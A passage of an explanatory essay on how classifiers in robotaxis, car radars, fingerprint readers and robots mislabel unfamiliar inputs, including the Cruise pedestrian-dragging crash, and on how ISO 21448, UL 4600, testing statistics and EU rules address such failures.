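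Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent to investigate. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, combined their findings into a single timeline. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), he advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible, which makes their admissions more credible.

The taxi had tracked the woman for more than half a minute before the Nissan hit her. After that collision, about two seconds before the taxi hit her, the software lost track of her and then recognised her only intermittently. The taxi would have avoided hitting her if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact. It sent its braking command about half a second after she entered the lane and hit her at 18.6 mph.

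Cruise's software handled one part of this better than Uber's by braking for an object it couldn't identify, because an occupied patch of road might contain a person. The serious failure came after the impact, when a different classifier took over.

The collision detection software chose what the taxi should do after a crash. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), the choice depended on who else was involved, how severe the collision seemed and whether the impact was at the front or the side. In many cases the taxi would pull over out of traffic, and in others it would stay where it was. The woman had hit the front bumper, but the software classified the collision as a side impact and commanded the taxi to pull over.

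The taxi's own body had partly hidden the pedestrian from its lidar. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the taxi also failed to detect that it was already in the lane next to the kerb, so the manoeuvre was pointless as well as dangerous.

The taxi moved off about a twentieth of a second after stopping and reached 7.7 mph. The woman's legs were in view of a camera on its left side throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. Then a wheel began to spin because her body was resisting the movement. A software check on the taxi's motion registered the wheel slip as a problem with its ability to move and stopped it, although the software had not identified the cause. Otherwise, the taxi might have dragged her as far as 30 metres.

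Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems and reported that an update would have kept the taxi stationary in the same circumstances. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, was already investigating how Cruise's vehicles behaved around pedestrians. California suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because it believed Cruise had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash.

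Some Cruise staff defended the software by calling the scenario "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". Koopman replies that the taxi had much of the information it needed. Almost five seconds before the taxi hit the woman, its software had predicted that her path and the Nissan's could meet, but it did not consider collisions between other road users. One of the taxi's cameras recorded the Nissan hitting her. Exponent acknowledged that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and not driven on without investigating.

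### A tilted radar and a covered fingerprint reader

Sometimes a machine misreads a familiar object because its sensor is misaligned. Ford recalled some 2023 Escape cars because the factory might have fitted their cruise-control radar at the wrong angle. The radar measures where an object lies relative to its own direction, so a small tilt changes the position the software calculates. According to the US recall notice, reproduced in Justia's *FORD ESCAPE 2023*, the system could mistake something overhead for an object in the car's path. The car might then slow or stop unexpectedly, and Transport Canada (2024) adds that its collision warnings and emergency braking might not work properly. Dealers fixed the problem by correcting the radar's angle, without needing a new class or more training examples.

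A fingerprint reader failed in a similar way, though nobody was hurt. *You Call This Artificial “Intelligence”?*, from the American research organisation MITRE, describes a woman who fitted a $3 screen protector to her phone and found that anybody's fingerprint would unlock it. Customers were told to stop using fingerprints until the company had fixed the code. MITRE does not explain how the protector caused the fault, but it may have added the same pattern to every reading, so that different fingers looked alike to the sensor.

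A fingerprint reader works like a class model of its owner and should reject everyone else's fingers. With the screen protector on, it accepted them. Even a machine designed to reject unfamiliar inputs depends on its sensor still measuring the same thing as when the developers set the limit for rejection.

MITRE also cites a preliminary analysis of the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in which a faulty sensor wrongly indicated a stall and an automated system pushed the nose down. Other sensors gave different readings, and Boeing later fitted all models with an alert for such disagreements. The input was false before any software interpreted it, but comparing two sensors could reveal the fault without determining which was right.

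### Causes and excuses

The cases can be sorted by what went wrong, although most of the serious ones had several causes.

| Case | Output | Action | Harm | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasting robot | Prosciutto, bacon | Spoke | None | Unlisted object |
| Fingerprint reader | Owner | Unlocked the phone | Lost security | Known object, new conditions |
| Ford radar | Object in path | Could slow or stop the car | Higher risk of a crash | Known object, new conditions |
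| Tempe | Vehicle, bicycle, other | Drove on | One death | Faulty tracking and logic, missing safeguard |
| Cruise | Side impact | Pulled over | Serious injury | Faulty tracking and logic, missing safeguard |
| Goseong | Probably "box present" | Gripped | One death | Missing safeguard |
| Queensland | Unknown | Restarted | Three broken ribs | Missing safeguard |

Only the hand that the tasting robot called ham was clearly an object the machine had no label for. The man in Goseong would have been another if the robot had taken him for a box, but the police rejected that explanation. In Tempe, "pedestrian" was one of the available labels. In San Francisco, the software could have labelled the collision a frontal impact and kept the car where it was.

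"Out-of-distribution" describes the covered fingerprint reader well, if the developers hadn't tested it with that kind of protector. It also partly explains why Cruise's software lost track of the woman, because few recordings of ordinary traffic will show a pedestrian flying off one car and disappearing beneath the sensors of another. But the term doesn't explain why the taxi drove on after hitting something it had treated as a possible person. The designers could have required the taxi to stay stopped after any such collision, however unusual the events before it.

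An out-of-distribution input is an even weaker explanation for the Tempe crash. People cross roads away from crossings in every city, and Uber's cars recorded city streets as they drove, so the company's data almost certainly included examples. A person pushing a bicycle is less common and might have made the labels less stable. But the engineers had chosen to make the system discard an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and to assign no destination to pedestrians away from crossings. Blaming the crash on an unfamiliar input would make the effects of those decisions look like bad luck.

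A useful test is whether a rule could have prevented the harm without identifying the object. A machine can record an object's positions, or stop its arm when anything enters its workspace, without labeling the object correctly. If such a rule was available, the unfamiliar input explains why the classifier failed, but not why the failure hurt someone.

The tasting robot differed from the other machines mainly in what its output controlled. Its labels were no better than theirs. "Bicycle" describes a woman pushing a bicycle more closely than "prosciutto" describes a reporter's hand. The mistakes of Uber's software would probably have been as harmless as the robot's if it had only displayed its labels on a screen while an attentive person drove. A tasting robot that controlled a meat slicer could have cut off the reporter's finger by making the same mistake.

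Giving the software less control is not always safer, though. In Tempe, part of the harm came from a restriction that stopped the software from braking hard when it finally recognised the danger. If hitting a pedestrian is a thousand times as bad as braking hard for nothing, then under Chow's rule the car should brake whenever the chance of a real hazard is above about one in a thousand. A car that followed this rule with poor sensors might brake constantly, which is why Uber wanted to check first. But the car kept getting closer to the woman during the check.

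Once Cruise's taxi had stopped, the trade-off was the opposite one. Staying would have blocked a lane, and the company had already drawn public criticism for stranded vehicles that held up traffic, but moving could crush anyone underneath. Cruise's software waited a twentieth of a second before driving on, compared with the full second Uber's software waited before braking. Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear that the taxi had hit a pedestrian, but by then it was already dragging her.

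## Designing and testing machines for inputs nobody listed

The engineers who designed the cars in Tempe and San Francisco had to decide in advance what a car would do when it mislabeled an object. Traditional reliability engineering, the study of how machines fail, deals mostly with parts that break, but a classifier can mislabel an object even when every part works as designed.

### Wrong answers from working parts

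Suppose the lamp in a tasting robot has a 1% chance of burning out within a year. If the robot has a spare that fails independently, the chance that both burn out is 1% of 1%, or 0.01%. A technician can also replace a dead lamp, and the robot then works as before.

A second robot of the same model would probably also call a hand ham, and so would the first robot with all its parts replaced, so neither remedy helps. How often the mistake happens depends on how often people put their hands on the sensor, not on the age of the lamp.

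Car makers deal with the two problems under separate standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO 26262 covers faults such as a broken component or a programming error. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) covers systems that can behave dangerously even without such faults, a subject usually called "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment Framework for Automated Vehicles* (2021) describes the older approach as concerned with malfunctioning parts inside the system, and SOTIF with things outside it that the sensors and software can't perceive.

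ISO 21448 traces dangerous behaviour to a functional insufficiency, which is either a gap in the specification or a technical limit, such as a sensor's range. The insufficiency leads to dangerous behaviour only when a triggering condition exposes it. In one of ISO's examples, an emergency braking system on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes. In another, a car can't handle an uncommon road sign because nobody included it in the specification. The uncommon sign, like the reporter's hand, is an object nobody listed.

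The triggering condition for the tasting robot was a hand on the sensor. If nobody had planned for objects other than food, the specification had a gap that a rule for such objects could fill. If the sensor couldn't tell skin from cured pork, the robot also had a technical limit that only a different measurement could overcome.

A triggering condition hurts someone only if they are exposed to its result. Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024), in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, point out that ISO 21448 requires developers to allow for any connection between the condition and the exposure. Suppose a meat slicer has the robot's sensor next to its blade. A hand covers the sensor in one reading out of 1,000, and somebody is within reach of the blade in one reading out of 100. Every hand on the sensor belongs to a person within reach of the blade,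 so one reading in 1,000 is dangerous. Multiplying the two rates as if they were independent would wrongly give one in 100,000.

### The four areas of ISO 21448

ISO 21448 classifies the situations a system may encounter by whether the developers know about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. The examples here are for an imagined tasting robot that gives health advice.

| Area | Known to the developers? | Hazardous? | Example |
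|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | A listed ham on a clean sensor |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | A biscuit with too little nut in it for the sensor to detect |
| 3 | No | Yes | A medicated sweet that the robot names as an ordinary one |
| 4 | No | No | A plastic cup that the robot calls bacon, to general amusement |

The aim is to shrink areas 2 and 3. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) explains that finding a hazard moves it from area 3 to area 2, and dealing with it moves it from area 2 to area 1. For example, once somebody has thought of the medicated sweet, the developers can block health advice about sweets. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) says the standard's original feature was its explicit treatment of area 3.

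The size of an area represents the number of situations in it, and Reichenbächer and colleagues warn against reading it as the amount of risk. If developers remove 90 of a robot's 100 hazardous situations, the risk may hardly fall, because the remaining ten may be the ones that happen often or do serious harm.

"Known" here means that the developers have thought of the input, whether or not it appears in the training data. A developer who has never stored the spectrum of a hand can still foresee that visitors will touch the sensor. The hand then belongs in area 2, and the developer can plan for it without new training data. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) therefore oversimplifies when it gives out-of-distribution inputs as an example of area 3.

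Developers first set an acceptance criterion, such as no more than one accident in a given number of kilometres, and turn it into a testing target, such as an endurance run of a given length without hazardous behaviour. They test known hazardous situations directly and use statistical testing to estimate the risk from unknown ones. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a worked safety argument for a pedestrian braking system, any new hazard found in the final tests is added to the known ones, and the developers change the design if the remaining risk is too high. Under the standard, developers decide how much risk is acceptable. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) counts 16 suggested methods for judging the remaining risk but notes that the standard gives no figures for the number or probability of hazardous situations.

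### Safeguards and their gaps

A stated operating domain specifies the conditions in which a machine should work. For the tasting robot, these might be listed foods, a clean sensor and a member of staff present. Stating the domain takes little effort and prevents many errors, but only if somebody enforces it. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, observe that engineers have traditionally left enforcement to a human operator, such as a pilot who avoids extreme weather. A driverless car must not start a trip outside its operating domain, and must respond safely if a sudden downpour puts it outside that domain. The car may not detect that it has left. In one of their examples, a system trained on too few people in yellow clothes fails to recognise a construction worker in yellow as a person.

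An operating domain can have numerical limits. *When and How Severely* (2026), which tested driving models with noise added to their sensor data, found that a single noise limit was stricter than necessary in four of six driving situations. It proposes a separate limit for each situation and a cap on the share of severe failures. The cap is useful because two kinds of noise can push a car equally far off course on average, but one may cause mostly small errors and the other mostly dangerous ones.

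An input range check rejects readings that are impossible or that no listed food could produce. In the four-food example, the stored foods contain 35% to 70% water and 5% to 45% fat. A check with those limits rejects the plastic cup, which reads as 0% water and 60% fat, and it would reject many readings from a broken lamp. It accepts the hand, at 65% water and 15% fat. Because it checks each number separately, it also accepts a reading of 55% water and 5% fat, which is 0.16 from the nearest stored food. A novelty detector with a distance limit of 0.10 rejects that combination but still accepts the hand.

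A second sensor can detect what the first one misses if it measures a different property. A thermometer could distinguish a warm hand from chilled ham without any training on food, but it would not help with ham straight from the oven.

Limiting what an output may trigger reduces the harm from a wrong answer even when the error goes undetected. ISO suggests comparing a lane-keeping system's unwanted steering correction with a gust of wind from the side. If the system can't push the car harder than a gust that drivers routinely handle, a driver can probably handle the mistake too. But the same limit also weakens the correction when the car really is leaving its lane.

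A machine that rejects an input needs a safe fallback. For a car this is often a stop, which ISO 21448 calls a minimal risk condition. Koopman and Widen list cases in which stopping caused other problems. San Francisco's emergency services reported at least 55 incidents of robotaxis interfering with their work, a figure the fire department later raised to 74. Even if stopping is safe for one car, it can block a district when 50 cars do it at once. In another case they list, a line of robotaxis stopped after a concert overloaded the mobile phone network.

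The machine can log the inputs it rejects, so that developers learn what people put in front of it. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) says that a new assessment and any necessary updates must follow when evidence contradicts a design assumption that made the system look safer than it is. But a log of rejections leaves out the worst mistakes, such as a hand that the robot accepted as ham. Developers therefore also need to check a random sample of accepted readings, which is slow work. If one reading in 10,000 is a hand that the robot calls ham, and a person checks 1% of readings, they will find about one such mistake in every million readings.

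### Two checks with the same blind spot

Adding safeguards helps less than it seems to when they fail on the same inputs. Suppose two checks each miss 10% of unlisted objects. If their misses are independent, both miss only 10% of 10%, or 1%. If they always miss the same objects, both miss 10%, and the second check adds nothing. In general, when each check misses a share p,

share missed by both = p² + ρ·p·(1 − p)

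where ρ is the correlation between their misses, 0 for independent checks and 1 for fully dependent ones. With p at 10%, a correlation of only 0.1 nearly doubles the joint misses, from 1% to 1.9%. A correlation of 0.5 raises them to 5.5%.

The two checks needn't influence each other for this to happen. Suppose nine in ten unlisted objects are easy to detect, and each check misses 2% of them. The rest look like food, and each check misses 82% of those. Each check then misses 10% overall. Even if each check's misses are random within each type, 6.8% of all unlisted objects get past both checks, nearly seven times the 1% you would get by multiplying the two overall miss rates.

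This is why a camera and a spectrometer may fail together if developers train both on the same foods. The sensors measure different things, but nobody has shown either program a hand. The camera's program may have learned to label pink, moist-looking objects "ham", and the spectrometer's may have learned to do the same for objects with a certain mixture of water, protein and fat. When both label a hand "ham", their agreement looks like confirmation, but if both are closed-set classifiers, neither can give the right answer.

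Developers can measure the dependence by testing both checks on the same objects. If each check misses 20 of 200 objects and their errors are independent, both should miss about two of the same objects. If they both miss the same 12, the checks share a weakness, and examining those objects might reveal it.

Using two checks also increases false alarms if either one alone can reject an input. If each wrongly rejects 5% of real foods, independently of the other, the robot rejects 9.75% of real foods. Requiring both to agree before rejecting cuts this to 0.25%, but the robot then accepts every unlisted object that either check misses.

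### What a clean test record shows

Suppose a robot makes no errors in n independent trials. If its true error rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest error rate that is still plausible, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials without an error, the developers can claim an error rate below about 1%. A robot with a true error rate of 1% would have only a 4.9% chance of completing 300 trials without an error. If the robot makes one error in the 300 trials, the developers can claim only that the rate is below about 1.6%.

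Demonstrating a low error rate takes a very long test. Showing that a slicer mistakes a hand for ham in fewer than one reading per million takes three million trials without that mistake. To show that it has fewer than one serious accident per 100 million kilometres, a car would have to drive 300 million kilometres without one. Strictly, the count starts again after any software change that could affect the result, so developers also rely on simulation and on arguments about the design.

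The trials must be independent. Ten readings from each of 30 slices make 300 readings, but if the robot misreads a given slice either every time or never, the developers have only 30 independent trials, and the upper limit is nearly 10%.

The result also applies only to inputs like those in the test, in the same proportions. If all 300 trials used listed foods, the record contains no information about hands. Even trials drawn at random from real use can miss a rare problem. Suppose one reading in 1,000 is of a hand and the robot gets every hand wrong. There is a 74% chance that 300 random readings will include no hands, so the robot will probably have a perfect record. The claim of an error rate below 1% would still be true, because hands account for only 0.1% of readings, but it would be no help to someone who wants to know what the robot does with hands.

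Developers can test hands separately. If the robot rejects the hands of all 300 volunteers, it probably accepts fewer than 1% of such hands. But if the volunteers were all office workers with warm, dry hands, that figure may not hold for cooks with cold, wet ones. Developers still need to measure risk after release, and *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) includes checking the accuracy of the original risk estimate once the cars are on the road.

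### The tasting robot redesigned

Four changes would have made the tasting robot's mistake less likely, and less serious if it happened anyway.

The first is a check for a living hand. A simple touch sensor isn't enough, because many respond to anything moist that conducts electricity, and a touchscreen will respond to a sausage. A pulse is more distinctive. Each heartbeat slightly changes the amount of blood in the skin, and therefore how much light the skin reflects, whereas a slice of ham gives a steady reading. The check would work best with its own lamp, because haemoglobin absorbs mainly visible light and little of the longer-wave infrared light useful for analysing food. It would also need a few seconds to detect several beats, but the robot already took a few seconds to answer. It could miss a cold or gloved hand, and a wobbling piece of ham might set it off.

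The second change is a class model for each food, with a limit beyond which the robot gives no name. In the four-food example, the ham model rejects the plastic cup and the cooked chicken but accepts the hand. The pulse check catches the hand but misses the other two, so the two checks work well together.

Suppose visitors present 1,000 unlisted objects: 600 hands, 200 cups and 200 cured meats that aren't in the dictionary. The pulse check catches 95% of the hands and nothing else. The class models reject 10% of the hands, 99% of the cups and 30% of the meats. These rates are invented, and the table assumes the two checks are independent on hands.

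| Safeguards | Hands named as food | Cups named as food | Unlisted meats named as listed ones | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 200 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Pulse check only | 30 | 200 | 200 | 430 |
| Class models only | 540 | 2 | 140 | 682 |
| Both | 27 | 2 | 140 | 169 |

The figure of 27 hands could be anything from zero to 30. If the hands that escape the pulse check are gloved, the class models will probably reject them because the sensor is reading rubber, but cold hands will still resemble ham.

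The third change is mainly for unlisted meats, which account for most of the remaining errors. The robot now says "closest stored match: prosciutto" instead of "prosciutto". This catches no errors, but the answer is true even when the object is a salami, or a hand that gets past both checks. Listeners also learn that the robot has only compared the object with a list. Some people will ignore the first three words, particularly after the robot has been right 50 times in a row, and the wording makes no difference to software that uses the name.

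The fourth change is therefore that the robot should withhold health advice after any rejection. The advice software should receive an explicit instruction to give no advice. If it instead receives an empty name and treats it as "no known allergens", a rejection becomes more dangerous than a wrong name. Uber's software had an "other" label, but the car still drove on because the software's designers had attached the wrong response to that label.

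This last safeguard doesn't cover the 169 objects that the robot still names. The robot could give bad advice about any of them, and its advice about a listed food could also be wrong if the food contains a trace of nuts. For allergies, the robot should refer the user to the packet, whatever its sensors report.

### What the rules require, and from when

Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory. UL 4600, an American standard for vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision, requires a safety case. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) defines this as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a product is safe for a particular use. UL explains that the maker must argue credibly that its sensors will detect and classify the relevant objects within the operating domain, but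 the third edition, published in March 2023, doesn't prescribe particular sensors. Underwriters Laboratories describes the requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" and expects design teams to add to its checklists.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, deals with artificial intelligence in road vehicles. According to ISO (2024), it focuses on machine learning and covers wrong outputs from AI components, systematic errors and random hardware errors. The contents list of a draft, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), includes ways to restrict wrong outputs and to set thresholds. ISO already lists both ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 as due for revision.

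The main standard for factory robots is ISO 10218, which ISO revised in February 2025. In the trade press, Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* presents the change as a clarification. Part 1 of the standard excludes service robots and consumer products to which the public has access (ISO, 2025). A tasting robot at a world's fair would therefore fall outside it, although ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* notes that the standard's principles can be useful for other robots. The new edition also doesn't apply to robots made before its publication, such as the one in Goseong.

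European Union law is compulsory, but much of it doesn't apply yet. The Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive, takes effect on 20 January 2027. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), it covers software, autonomous systems and artificial intelligence, so it could apply to a vision system that detects people near a machine. Harmonised standards would show manufacturers in detail how to meet its AI requirements, but they are not yet available.

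Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, including those in their surroundings, for example through backup systems. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by their own EU safety laws.

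Article 15 will not apply directly to machinery, because the same regulation moved machinery to a list of products for which most of the AI Act's requirements apply through sector-specific law. Cars were already on that list. The European Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. For products still directly under the Act, a model first sold before the relevant date can usually stay on sale without meeting the new requirements, as long as it is unchanged.

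A machine component counts as a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its "failure or malfunctioning" would endanger them. A camera that stops a slicer when it detects a hand clearly qualifies, while a scanner that only grades ham for quality generally doesn't. It is debatable how the definition applies to a classifier that works as built but misidentifies a hand, because that error isn't a malfunction in the older sense used in reliability engineering.

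### The dispute over unknown hazards

Koopman and Widen accept that ISO 21448 provides for repeated improvement, but object that its method still depends on developers being able to find enough hazards before release to make the remaining risk acceptable. This may be impossible if the hazards are heavy-tailed, meaning that there are very many of them and each is very rare.

Testing removes less of the danger when that danger is spread over many rare hazards. Suppose a car has ten hazards, each of which occurs once in 1,000 hours of driving, so that together they cause one dangerous event every 100 hours. A test of 100,000 hours will reveal all ten, and the developers can fix them. Now suppose the car has 10,000 hazards, each of which occurs once in a million hours. The total is again one dangerous event every 100 hours, but the same test reveals only about 950 of the hazards. After the developers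 fix those, the car still has a dangerous event about every 110 hours.

Defenders of the standard can reply that it requires statistical evidence about unknown situations before release, so it doesn't depend on a complete list, and that the 2022 edition added a section on monitoring after release. Statistics can also reveal a heavy tail. A method that I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's estimates the chance that the next event will be of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of events. In the first example, the estimate is zero. In the second, about 905 of the roughly 1,000 events in the test are of a kind seen only once, so the estimate is about 90%, which clearly shows that the car isn't ready.

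So the developers can learn that many hazards remain, but not what they are. Koopman and Widen consider UL 4600 better suited to this situation because it allows for substantial uncertainty at release. It requires companies to track measurements, called safety performance indicators, that can show when an assumption in the safety case is failing, and to make improvements in response. Koopman and Widen would also remove the phrase "in a given environment" from the definition of a safety case, so that a company could not defend an accident by pointing out that conditions were outside the operating domain.

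That proposal closes a loophole, but no finite test can show that a company has met the duty it creates. Monitoring also exposes people to danger. In the second example, another 100,000 hours of driving would reveal roughly 860 more hazards but involve about 900 more dangerous events, this time among the public. A rule that limits a car's speed when its sensor readings conflict, or stops a blade whenever anything but a closed food tray is in front of it, can reduce the harm from those events before anyone has identified their causes. It also makes the car slower and the slicer less convenient, so manufacturers have a commercial reason to prefer a longer list of known hazards.
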